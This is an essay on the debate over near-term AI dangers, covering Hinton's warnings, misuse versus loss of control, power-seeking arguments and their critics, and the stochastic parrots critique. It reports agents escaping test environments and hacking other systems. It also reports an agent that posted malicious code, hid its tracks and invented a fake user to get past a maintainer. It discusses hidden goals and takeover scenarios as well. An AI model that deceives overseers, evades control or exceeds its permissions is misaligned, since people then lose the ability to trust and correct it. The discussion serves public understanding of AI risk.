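# Chatbots that know more than their users, and the people who would misuse them: the debate over near-term AI dangers

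## What Hinton warned of in 2023, and the terms of the debate

The debate over near-term AI dangers concerns the harm that artificial intelligence could do within the next few years, especially through deliberate misuse. Researchers had argued about this for some time, mostly among themselves, when Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 and described his worries to the press. Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist and cognitive psychologist then aged 75, had worked since the 1970s on neural networks, mathematical models that roughly mimic the brain and that underlie today's chatbots. Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, recounts that Hinton joined Google in 2013, when it bought his small firm for $44 million, and that he shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize. He was an authority on how such networks learn, but not obviously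 on crime, war or regulation, and in the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google* he called himself an expert on the science and not on policy.

### The interviews of May 2023

The New York Times published its interview with Hinton on 1 May, and the BBC spoke to him the next day. Together, the interviews contain four claims, which press reports tended not to distinguish although the reasons behind them are quite different.

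Hinton told the BBC that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, "eclipses a person in the amount of general knowledge it has", and by a long way. He gave the BBC no figure, but he gave several elsewhere: "hundreds of times more" than any single human, in AP's *4 Dangers That Most Worry AI Pioneer Geoffrey Hinton*; a thousand times as much, in a conference talk that Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*; and thousands of times more, in PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023). All of these date from about one week, so they are best read as impressions. Hinton estimated that a system like ChatGPT has about a trillion connections, while the brain has some 100 trillion. He inferred that if the smaller network nevertheless holds more facts, it probably has a better way of getting information into its connections.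 He also pointed out that identical copies can pool what each has learned.

Hinton was more cautious about reasoning. He said GPT-4 was "not as good" as a person at it, though it could already do simple reasoning, and he expected it to improve quickly. AP summarized him as concluding that AI systems might already be outsmarting people, but he told the BBC that, as far as he could tell, they were not yet more intelligent than us, though they soon might be. His forecast of quick improvement has held up well. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with guidance from over 100 experts, reports that leading systems have reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions.

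Hinton's most widely repeated remark came from the Times interview, where he said it was "hard to see" how anyone could keep "the bad actors from using it for bad things". Prakash's account suggests he was thinking largely of fake text and images, so many that the average person could no longer tell what was true. He did not say why prevention would be so hard, but he did not think it hopeless. On PBS he proposed that governments treat unlabelled AI video like counterfeit money, with prison terms of ten years, and AP reports that he suggested a treaty on AI weapons modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention.

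The BBC then asked Hinton to elaborate on the bad actors. He described a worst case, "kind of a nightmare scenario", in which a ruler such as Vladimir Putin gives robots the ability to set their own sub-goals, one of which might turn out to be getting more power. The ruler is a malicious user, but the harm comes from machines pursuing an aim he never gave them. Within one answer, Hinton had moved from people who misuse AI to AI that escapes human control. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’* (Taylor, 2023) gets to the second danger even sooner, opening with chatbots like ChatGPT that begin to seek power and mentioning the ruler only later.

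Reports of Hinton's warning often leave out his reasons for continuing AI development. He told the BBC that he expected many more benefits than risks "in the shorter term", so he did not think development should stop, and that China would take a big lead if the United States stopped. He had not signed the March 2023 open letter in which more than a thousand technologists and researchers asked for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. On PBS he called the request "completely unrealistic", given what AI could do for reading medical scans, designing solar cells and forecasting floods, and he asked instead that spending on control rise from about 1 per cent of the total to something like half. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) nonetheless attributes the letter's phrase "profound risks to society and humanity" to him.

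Hinton's position was not entirely consistent, because he had also told the Times that companies should not scale the technology up further until they understood whether they could control it, which sounds like a pause. Brown's report of the conference talk suggests one way to reconcile the two. Hinton said there that stopping might be rational but that it was naive to expect it, so his objection may have been that a pause was not feasible. But he told the BBC that the benefits were the reason to continue, and he seems to have held both views without ranking them.

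### From language models to agents

A language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict text. Training software gives the network a passage, and the network assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The software then slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts affect one another, to make the actual next word more probable. It repeats this step an enormous number of times over books, websites and computer code. Facts end up in the weights without anyone entering them one by one, because encoding the capital of Mongolia, for example, helps the network predict sentences about Mongolia. A chatbot is a language model that a company offers for people to converse with.

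Hinton granted on PBS that this amounts to autocomplete, but he thought that really good autocomplete requires an understanding of what people are saying. Sceptics drew the opposite conclusion from the same description, and *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists "spicy autocorrect" among their dismissals. This dispute may matter less for misuse than the fact that weights are a file, and anyone who has the file can copy and run it.

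In May 2023 the BBC could still tell its readers that ChatGPT "can only offer text answers to a query". An agent does more, because its developers have connected the language model to tools such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes a command, ordinary software carries the command out and returns the result as further text, and the model writes the next command in the light of it, over and over, until the task is finished or somebody intervenes. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, catalogued 30 widely used products of this kind. To qualify, a product had to

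- do most of a task without continuous input from the user,
- break a broad objective into smaller ones, with at least three uses of a tool on its own account,
- change things in its surroundings, which in practice meant being able to write to a computer,
- cope with vague instructions and unfamiliar tasks.

Of the 30 products, 24 came out or received major agentic features in 2024 and 2025. Some are chatbots with tools attached, others operate a browser, and the largest group automates office work for businesses.

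This changes how harm occurs. A chatbot usually does damage through somebody who acts on its output, for instance by running malicious code it wrote. Staufer and colleagues point out that an agent can attack a website directly. Hinton made the same comparison in 2025, according to PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades*. By the end of 2025, the ability at the centre of his nightmare scenario, setting sub-goals, had become a requirement for inclusion in a list of commercial products. That alone does not bring the scenario closer to being true, because an office agent's sub-goals serve a request that somebody made, whereas the scenario needs a system that seeks power and that nobody can correct. But it was a mistake to assume in 2023 that no sane company would build the scenario's first ingredient.

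### Knowledge, reasoning and insight

Much of the argument about whether chatbots are "smarter" than their users mixes up three abilities: knowledge, reasoning and insight. Knowledge is the facts one holds, such as that a certain drug thins the blood. Reasoning is drawing conclusions from facts. If a patient takes that drug and has an operation on Friday, the surgeon must plan for bleeding. Insight is seeing what matters in a problem that nobody has yet laid out. For example, a doctor might notice that an old man's confusion, which his family blames on age, began the week he fell, and consider a bleed in the brain.

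Hinton distinguished knowledge from reasoning when he spoke to the BBC, but he was less careful at the conference. He said there that AI systems can find trends no person could see, just as a doctor who had seen 100 million patients would have more insights than one who had seen a thousand. He was inferring insight from the number of cases, which is reasonable for patterns that recur across many patients. The inference needs further argument when a problem is unlike the earlier cases, because having seen more of them may not help. On PBS he described language models as models of human intuition, which reach answers through large learned patterns of activity and without step-by-step reasoning. Intuition is a fourth ability, or perhaps a part of insight, and it too differs from knowing many facts.

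Knowledge and insight don't always go together in practice. Bengio and colleagues call the capabilities of current systems "jagged" because a system may answer expert-level science questions yet miscount the objects in a picture or fail to recover from a basic error in a long task. A high score for knowledge therefore doesn't show whether a system has insight. The difference also matters for misuse, because a would-be attacker who lacks a fact can get it from a system that merely stores facts, while one whose attempt has failed for reasons he cannot see needs something closer to insight.

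### Kinds of harm

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system. A scammer who uses software to imitate a daughter's voice and calls her father for money is misusing AI. Loss of control is harm from a system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and cannot correct. For example, an agent assigned to keep a website running might copy itself to other machines and block every attempt to shut it down. Present harms come from systems already in use, and no one has to intend them. A company's hiring software may rank women lower because the company mostly hired men in the past.

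These categories overlap because misuse is defined by intent and present harms by timing, so the cloned voice belongs to both. Bengio and colleagues avoid this overlap by sorting risks by source into malicious use, malfunctions (which include loss of control) and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. The 2026 edition of their survey covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, so it leaves out bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition covered. The absence of hiring software from the 2026 edition is therefore no evidence that the problem has gone away.

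### Why "near-term" and "long-term" mislead

Public discussion in 2023 mostly used a simpler scheme. The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs* described the heart of the debate as whether the main dangers lay in the present or the future. Researchers had for years drawn a similar line between "near-term" and "long-term" issues, and *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) had already shown the problem with these labels. Each one combines answers to several questions: when an issue arises, how advanced an AI system it involves, how well anyone understands it, how severe it is and how many people it affects, and how long its consequences last. Prunkl and Whittlestone group these into four dimensions (capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity) and stress that each is a spectrum. Writers who use the labels often switch dimensions without noticing. For example,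 one definition they examine defines "near-term" by date, as what society is grappling with today, but "long-term" by the power of the technology.

The confusion has led people to answer arguments that nobody made. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who replied to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's case for worrying about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell then pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not depend on its coming soon. Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about how important and how tractable the problem was in the present.

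The labels work especially poorly for misuse, which includes both fraud committed with AI today and a pandemic that someone might cause with AI's help two years from now.

| Dimension | AI-assisted fraud today | AI-assisted pandemic in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Capability of the system | Already on the market | Already on the market, or somewhat better |
| When the harm arrives | Now | Soon |
| Certainty | Well documented, though poorly counted | Speculative, but hard to rule out |
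| Severity | Mostly one victim or one firm at a time | Possibly millions of deaths |
| Duration | Mostly short, apart from lost trust | Years or decades |

Fraud fits the near-term label fairly well. The pandemic is near-term in its first two rows and long-term in the other three, so either label is partly wrong. Calling it near-term groups it with issues that people think of as familiar and limited, while calling it long-term suggests that it can wait. The entries for certainty follow Bengio and colleagues, who find that cases of AI-aided scams are well documented but systematic data on their frequency and severity remain scarce. On biological weapons, they report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because prior tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Failing to rule this out falls well short of showing that a novice could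 succeed.

Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that much of the division among researchers comes from the tension between working on extreme harms and working on certain ones. The pandemic case supports them, because even people who agreed on its date could disagree about priorities. Some would still work on harms that already have victims, and others on the worst possible outcome. Bristow and colleagues add that the labels are unfair as well as vague. "Near-term" suggests that people who study discrimination are short-sighted, although discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future. "Long-term" makes those who study loss of control sound far-sighted, when loss of control might do serious harm within a decade.

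### Where the positions part

Bristow and colleagues trace much of the wider debate to differing estimates of the probability that AI systems will escape human control. People who think that probability is substantial will disagree with those who think it negligible about urgency, money and regulation, almost regardless of their other beliefs. But people who agree on the probability can still disagree about the bad actors Hinton warned of.

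People in this debate may disagree about whether a language model knows more than its user in any sense that matters, since it can hold a great many facts and still state false ones. They may also disagree about uplift, meaning how much more a malicious user achieves with an AI system than with the best other tools, such as a search engine. A model could know far more than its user and provide little uplift if the facts were easy to find anyway or if a lack of facts was not what held the user back. A company that runs its own chatbot can train it to refuse, filter its answers and ban accounts, but these measures are much less effective for an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download. Some hold that talk of extinction draws attention from people whom AI is already hurting, while others hold that a danger to everyone must come first even if it is unlikely.

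## The case that misuse and loss of control are both near

On 30 May 2023, four weeks after Hinton's interviews, an American non-profit called the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. Its signatories said that preventing extinction by AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who shared the Turing Award with him, signed it, along with hundreds of other experts and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

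The sentence leaves open how AI would cause the extinction. Someone could sign it with a terrorist's engineered virus in mind, or machines that nobody can switch off. Among people who take extinction seriously, two views have since become prominent. Hinton and Bengio think that the dangers of misuse and loss of control both come from the same growing capability, so both need work now. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, think that loss of control outweighs misuse so heavily that it hardly matters who the malicious users are.

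### One capability, two dangers

Hinton used to expect misuse sooner than loss of control. In June 2025 he told the podcast The Diary of a CEO that misuse accounted for "most of the risks and all of the short-term risks" (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* quotes that remark and his separate worry that AI would get "super smart" and find that it didn't need us. Fourteen months later he was talking about both dangers in the present tense. OpenAI and Anthropic had just disclosed that some of their models had escaped from test environments and hacked into other systems. *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026) reports that Hinton, speaking at a conference in Las Vegas, predicted "lots of nasty cyberattacks" and "more and more ability to escape control".

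Misuse and loss of control can both arise from the same skills. A system that can find a flaw in a program, exploit it, and try something else when the first attempt fails would be very useful to a thief. The same skills would let a system break out of a test environment without any malicious user, which is roughly what happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026. A company that improves these skills for honest customers who want their own software tested also makes its systems more capable of theft and escape.

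Misuse and loss of control both require capable systems, but they may not be equally near. Misuse also requires a person with bad intentions, and there are already plenty of those. Loss of control doesn't require a malicious person, but greater capability brings it nearer only if there is some reason to expect a system to pursue aims that its makers did not intend.

Bengio traces both dangers to agency, the capacity to plan and act. In his May 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, he argued that people might lose control of a powerful system because someone malicious deliberately gave it a murderous goal, or because it developed unintended sub-goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he co-wrote, attributed both misuse and irreversible loss of control to companies' push to build agents for nearly every task that people do. It proposed an alternative called Scientist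 AI, which would explain observations and answer questions, stating how uncertain it was, without having goals of its own. Scientist AI could also check actions that other agents proposed and block the dangerous ones. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

Even if one capability produces both dangers, his remedy suits loss of control better than misuse. A system without goals has no reason to seek power, but an accurate answer about a poison is as useful to a murderer as to a pharmacist, so someone must still decide whom the system should answer.

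### How identical copies pool what they learn

Hinton expects AI to keep growing more capable, partly because digital networks have an advantage over brains. In The New Yorker's *Geoffrey Hinton* in 2023, he called himself "a kind of latecomer" to worrying about AI and explained that digital intelligences can communicate knowledge to one another "much better than we can", a claim based on a standard engineering technique.

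Hinton explained in WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025) that learning means changing connection strengths. A company might want to train a language model on more text than one machine could process in a reasonable time.

1. The company makes several copies of the network, all with exactly the same weights.
2. It gives each copy different text. One copy gets medical journals, another gets court judgments, and so on.
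3. For each copy, training software works out a small change to every weight that would make that copy's text more probable.
4. The machines average these changes, weight by weight, and add the average to the weights of every copy.

If *w* stands for the full set of weights, *K* for the number of copies and Δ*w*₁ to Δ*w*ₖ for the changes that the copies' texts call for, the rule is:

*w* (new) = *w* (old) + (Δ*w*₁ + Δ*w*₂ + … + Δ*w*ₖ) / *K*

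For example, a weight might start at 0.500 in each of three copies of the model. Training on medical text would raise it by 0.040 in the first copy, training on court judgments would lower it by 0.010 in the second, and training on repair manuals would raise it by 0.030 in the third. The average is an increase of 0.020, so the weight becomes 0.520 in all three. The copies are identical again, and each now reflects the text that the other two processed. If the portions of text are the same size and the training method is the simplest one, this average is exactly the change that one copy would have made after processing all the text together.

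Averaging works because each weight has the same role in every copy. No two brains have the same wiring, so a surgeon's connection strengths would be useless in a student's head. The surgeon has to explain what she knows in sentences, and the student has to change his own connections until he can do something similar.

The difference in capacity is very large. If a model has a trillion connections, the figure that Hinton gives and Fortune (2023) also reports, and each weight takes 16 bits, one synchronisation can pass on 16 trillion bits. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that printed English carries about one bit per letter, because a reader can guess most letters from those before them. A sentence of a hundred letters therefore carries about a hundred bits, so one synchronisation can pass on as many bits as 160 billion such sentences contain. A person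 who spoke one sentence every five seconds, without sleeping, would need about 25,000 years to say them all.

That comparison somewhat overstates the machines' advantage. Shannon's figure measures how much a reader learns from a letter, while the 16 bits measure how much storage a weight takes up, and much of any weight change is noise or repetition. Researchers have compressed such changes several hundredfold with little loss. But even if only a thousandth of the capacity were useful, a synchronisation would still match 160 million sentences, so Hinton's conclusion would hold. That conclusion is only about sharing, though, and copies can share only what their data contain. If nobody has written down why a certain experiment keeps failing, a thousand copies won't learn the reason by reading.

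Popular accounts of the argument often miss a further limit, which is that the pooling happens in training. Once a company releases a chatbot, its weights normally stay fixed while people talk to it. A chatbot may seem to remember its user because software adds notes from earlier conversations to the text the model receives, but the other copies learn nothing from those notes. The company can add transcripts to the training data for its next model. Agents that run side by side can also send each other messages, but they have to do so in sentences. The argument explains how one model can come to hold more than anybody could read in a lifetime, but it does not support the idea that the copies collectively get cleverer with each doctor or criminal who consults them.

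*The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) recounts another reason to expect growth, which Hinton offered at a conference in New York in May 2026. Hinton argued that a model can reason from some of its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another. The contradiction shows that something needs correcting, so the model can improve without new data, much as AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, surpassed human experts once it could generate its own games. This is persuasive for mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. In other fields, a contradiction shows that one of two beliefs is false but not which one, and finding out may require a laboratory experiment.

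### Why a harmless goal might lead to a bid for power

The sub-goal argument is meant to explain why a system would turn on people, which the points above do not. An agent told only to raise a shop's sales will sell more if it is still running next month, and more again if it has a larger budget and access to more accounts. So it has a reason to avoid being switched off and to gain control of resources, although the shopkeeper asked for neither. The same holds if the goal is to cure a disease or win at chess.

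The best-known statement of this idea is Nick Bostrom's from 2012, which called it instrumental convergence. He wrote that certain intermediate aims help agents achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith later built a longer argument on this idea, which Thorstad (2026) summarizes before criticizing it in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The argument is that by 2070, companies will be able to build powerful agents at an acceptable cost and will have strong incentives to do so, but agents with the right goals will be much harder to build than agents with wrong goals that look good enough to sell. On this argument, some of the agents with wrong goals will seek power over people and eventually take all of it, which will be a catastrophe.

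*'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) summarizes the version of the argument that Hinton gave The Atlantic in September 2026. Suppose someone tells an AI system to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A really smart one would realize that people want less carbon dioxide because they want a better world to live in. Hinton thus concedes that a smart system would probably understand what people meant, but he fears it would still take control, "because that's the way to get stuff done". He thinks even a very benevolent system would push people aside if its task required it.

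The philosopher David Thorstad objects that the argument conflates claims of very different strength. Even if power is useful for many goals, agents may not pursue it, because they have more than one goal. Money would help Thorstad with many of his aims, but he says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The catastrophic conclusion requires the even stronger claim that many agents would seek so much power that humanity permanently lost its own. Thorstad calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and finds no good argument for it.

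The most rigorous attempt to support the sub-goal argument is a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021. For example, an agent that cares about the long run might have to end up switched off, at the desk in a room, or at the window in the same room. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to these outcomes. Being switched off has the highest reward in only two of them, so in the other four the agent does better to avoid it. If the room had 99 places, being switched off would have the highest reward in one case out of a hundred. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that most ways of assigning rewards favour keeping options open, and they conjectured that agents would therefore tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

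Thorstad's best reply is to replace the single off state with a large "Dreamland", a network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. The same theorem now implies that most rewards favour entering Dreamland. If that is a real prediction, engineers have an easy remedy, which is to provide a Dreamland. If it is absurd, because any sensible agent would see that counting sheep for ever is much like being off, then the number of states was never a good guide to behaviour. Thorstad rightly leans towards the second answer, since an agent's values come from its training and are not chosen at random. He would sooner help an old lady across the road than rob her. That he could also blackmail or murder her increases the number of possible value systems that favour crime, but doesn't make him any more dangerous. He also cites Dmitri Gallow's argument that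 even an agent that likes to keep its options open might not disempower people, since that would leave it with fewer agents to deal with.

So the theorem does not show that AI systems will seek power. Thorstad's argument that their training will probably give them decent values is weaker. Part of his evidence is a conversation in which he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to suppose that it was superintelligent and that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said no, and gave good moral reasons. But a model's answer to an ethical question may differ from what it does as an agent in the middle of a task.

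At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped to invent the method of training chatbots on people's ratings, described an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. According to *‘Sock puppets’* (Field, 2026), which reports his talk, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code to complete a challenge. When the person responsible for the software stood in its way, the agent covered its tracks and invented a second user to vouch for the request. It did this even though Claude could surely have explained, if asked, why it was wrong. Ben Goertzel, another computer scientist, told Egan after the summer's incidents that such models are "amoral" and were just trying to complete their goals.

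The case is evidence against Thorstad's optimism about values, but it does not answer his main objection. The agent deceived people to finish a job it had been given, and nothing in the account suggests that it sought lasting control over them. This is good evidence that agents adopt harmful sub-goals, but it gives no evidence that they pursue them as far as the argument for catastrophe requires.

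Hinton and Thorstad ultimately disagree about what an AI system will care about besides the goals people give it. Hinton told The Atlantic that the main concern of present systems is to achieve whatever goal people give them. In Toronto he said that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things. He proposes giving AI systems "maternal instincts", so that they care about people even when they are much cleverer (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). This would deliberately add the competing values that Thorstad expects a capable system to pick up in training.

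Whether AI systems are conscious is a side issue here. A chess program protects its queen without experiencing anything, and an agent could resist being switched off in the same way. The psychologist Gary Marcus objected to Hinton's habit of calling AI systems "beings" and replied that researchers are creating "interactive fiction". Lichtenberg suggests that the dangers are much less urgent if Hinton is wrong on this point, but that seems mistaken.

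### What Hinton said in the autumn of 2026

Hinton's nightmare scenario of May 2023 depended on a ruler like Putin to set it going. In the Atlantic interview, Hinton again mentioned Putin as someone who might give an AI system an evil goal, but he now said that "even if it's not a bad actor", the system might derive sub-goals that "cause it to want to get rid of people".

The forecast that attracted most attention came from Hinton, in an interview that The Guardian published on 3 November. Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”*, a Romanian report on the interview, says he expected a Chernobyl-type event by the end of 2026 or in 2027. Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027* explains that he was comparing scale, not predicting a nuclear accident, and that his examples were an AI-enabled attack on the power supply and an outage that stops the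 financial system for a week. He thought that society could recover from such an event and that it might make people pay attention. He compared the summer's break-ins with a lesser accident, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

Hinton gave a deadline and two fairly concrete examples, so people will be able to check his forecast, unlike most warnings about AI. But he gave no method for it, and it is unclear from his examples whether he had misuse or loss of control in mind. Criminals could use an AI system to black out a city, or an AI agent could do it while pursuing some task of its own, and for the first few days the people without electricity might not know which had happened. That is a practical reason to prepare for both dangers at once, even for someone who finds the sub-goal argument weak.

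In the same interview Hinton said, "It might be that we would have been better off never developing it." Tom's Guide dropped the first four words from its headline, which made the remark sound more certain than it was. TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off’* kept them, and it also reports that he denied being a "doomer" and said, "My gut is that we're still in control." His position had still changed since 2023, when he did not want development to stop, partly because China would take the lead. By November 2026 that argument no longer convinced him. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, reports for Channel 4 News that he doubted whether it justified Anthropic in pressing ahead, and she places him firmly among those who want to slow down. Tom's Guide notes that he told CNN it would be "foolish" to go on building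 such systems without first learning how to live with them.

In September he told The Atlantic that regulation should work like a steering wheel, not like brakes, which is hard to reconcile with his calling further development foolish. He may want regulation to steer development and a separate agreement to slow it, but he doesn't say so in the reports.

Hinton's sense of the timing also seems to come partly from Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. On 11 November Hinton said he had taken from Christiano's lectures the message that an AI takeover "could" come within 18 months, and that this was terrifying. He planned to repeat it to a group of government leaders that Friday. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde* (2026) sets the remark beside Christiano's own estimates, which are more qualified. In September Christiano had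 put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 15 per cent over three years. In Toronto he spoke of roughly even odds, but only if the laboratories build as fast as they can and nobody intervenes. These are one expert's personal judgments, and Hinton's "could" conveys very little of their detail. Hinton's own figure, a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction within thirty years, dates from December 2024 and is just as subjective. When Channel 4 News asked him whether AI might exterminate mankind, he said only that there was "a significant chance".

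### The view that a superhuman system would serve nobody

Yudkowsky and Soares regard such numbers as far too low. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, they argue that if any company or government builds a superhuman AI with methods like today's, everyone will die, including the builders. When they say that a system "wants" something, they mean only that it reliably steers towards it. Their case has five main premises.

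The argument begins with how companies make AI systems. Engineers design the training procedure, but nobody chooses what ends up in the weights, and nobody can yet read it off. Thorstad grants that even current systems are difficult to interpret. A system whose goals we cannot read may still have good ones, and we trust people without reading their brains because we can judge them by their record. But a good record may not show that an AI system has good goals, since a system with something to hide would have every reason to build one up while it was weak. Thorstad notes that a system bent on disempowering humanity would be unlikely to announce it.

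The next claim is that training a system for one goal tends to give it a different one, which matched the intended goal only under training conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar kept them alive, yet people now invent sweeteners with no calories. Computer scientists have produced small examples. One program was rewarded for having few dry tomatoes in view, and it put a bucket over its head. Another had learned to open chests with keys, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad answers that these were very simple systems, and that a model trained on text from nearly every area of human knowledge is much less likely to make such mistakes. This objection probably has the most evidence behind it, since chatbots understand what people mean far better than people expected ten years ago.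 But understanding what people mean doesn't ensure that a system will do it, as the sock puppets in Christiano's story illustrate.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a system with the wrong goals would have no use for people, who take up energy and materials and might switch it off or build a rival. One objection is that misalignment comes in degrees. In Thorstad's example, a system that gave slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would hardly kill them. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have to show that small errors in values become lethal. They think so because a sufficiently powerful system would pursue its goals to an extreme, and very few extremes include people. Nobody has good evidence on whether a trained system would do this.

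They also hold that such a system would win. Hinton agrees, and told Channel 4 News that it "could easily get rid of us". Critics reply that intelligence is not the same as power, since a system needs chips and electricity, which people supply, and experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. Hinton said in Las Vegas that an attacker has to succeed only once while a defender must succeed every time. But people might well have the advantage in the early stages of a takeover, because the system would have to stay hidden at every step and they would have to catch it only once, as they caught this summer's agents.

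The last premise is that there will be no second attempt. Hinton shares it. He told The Guardian that "if it takes over, you don't get a second chance", as Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* reports. The objection is that AI improves in steps, so weaker systems will display the same faults while people can still correct them. Hinton assumes something similar when he forecasts a Chernobyl, a disaster bad enough to teach a lesson but mild enough to survive. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a safety method tested only on systems too weak to win hasn't been tested on the systems that matter. They are right, but that doesn't mean we can learn nothing from the earlier tests.

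The argument needs all five premises, so doubts about them compound. Someone who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were, would put the chance that everyone dies at about 33 per cent. That is a horrifying figure, and higher than Hinton's, but far below the near-certainty in the book's title.

Some critics dismiss the argument without addressing its premises. Jerry Kaplan, who lectures at Stanford, calls extinction by AI "a made-up risk" in Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, and compares it to the chance that aliens will land tomorrow. He blames science fiction for the fear. He may be right about the source of the fear, but companies are spending fortunes to develop AI, which makes it unlike an alien landing, and the comparison doesn't identify which premise is false.

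If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, malicious users are mostly irrelevant. A dictator who obtained a superhuman system could not use it as a weapon, because it would not do what he wanted, and he would die along with his enemies. He would matter only as one more person who might build such a system. Hinton disagrees, since he still worries about what goals Putin might give an AI system. The two views differ on whether anyone can give a superhuman system a goal that it will keep. If someone can, it matters enormously who does, and misuse remains a danger however capable the systems become.

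The argument concerns systems that do not yet exist. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, but this would leave today's models available to the people who misuse them.

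## The case against putting superhuman AI at the centre

Some of Hinton's earliest critics regard today's AI companies as the danger, and an international halt to superhuman AI would leave those companies in business. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Meredith Whittaker argue that AI already hurts people, that particular firms and agencies are responsible, and that talk of machine minds helps them escape blame. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also think superhuman AI gets too much attention, but for different reasons. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and they are wary of emergency restrictions on the companies that build it.

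### Form without meaning

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot", asked whether language models had become too big. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote it with colleagues including Gebru and Mitchell, who led Google's research on the ethics of AI at the time. They argued partly that large models harm people who get few of the benefits. They cited an estimate that one way of designing and training a network emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. They also objected that text from the internet over-represents young people, rich countries and bigots, and they wanted developers to collect only as much text as they could document.

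The paper's best-known argument is that a language model can learn which words tend to go together but not what they mean. It trains only on the forms of language, which are sounds or written marks, and not on what speakers use them to convey. Bender and Alexander Koller had illustrated this in 2020 with an imaginary octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two castaways on separate desert islands. After listening for long enough, it can imitate one of them in small talk. But when a bear attacks the other castaway and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

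Bender and colleagues thought that even if models have no access to meaning, their output makes sense to us because readers supply the meaning themselves. When people talk, each keeps track of what the other believes and intends. We do this automatically, even when we read an author we have never met, so we also do it with a machine's text, although no one is trying to tell us anything. Bender and colleagues defined a stochastic parrot as a system that stitches together linguistic forms it has seen according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning".

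This case had experimental support. Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao tested whether BERT, a Google model, could pick the assumption that made an argument work. It scored 77 per cent, nearly as well as untrained people. But words such as "not" appeared more often in the right answers. When the researchers rewrote the test to remove that clue, BERT did no better than chance.

That is good evidence about BERT, which dates from 2018, but it cannot rule out understanding in later models. Only the theoretical argument could do that, and I am not sure the octopus thought experiment is enough to support it. The octopus has overheard only small talk, while a language model has read many descriptions of bears by people who have seen them. Companies now also train models on pictures, and an agent gets back the results of its own commands, so these systems no longer learn from text alone.

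### Who should answer for the harm

The March 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause cited the parrots paper among its evidence, to its authors' annoyance. Mitchell complained that it was unclear what would count as more powerful than GPT-4, and said that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (Reuters, *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

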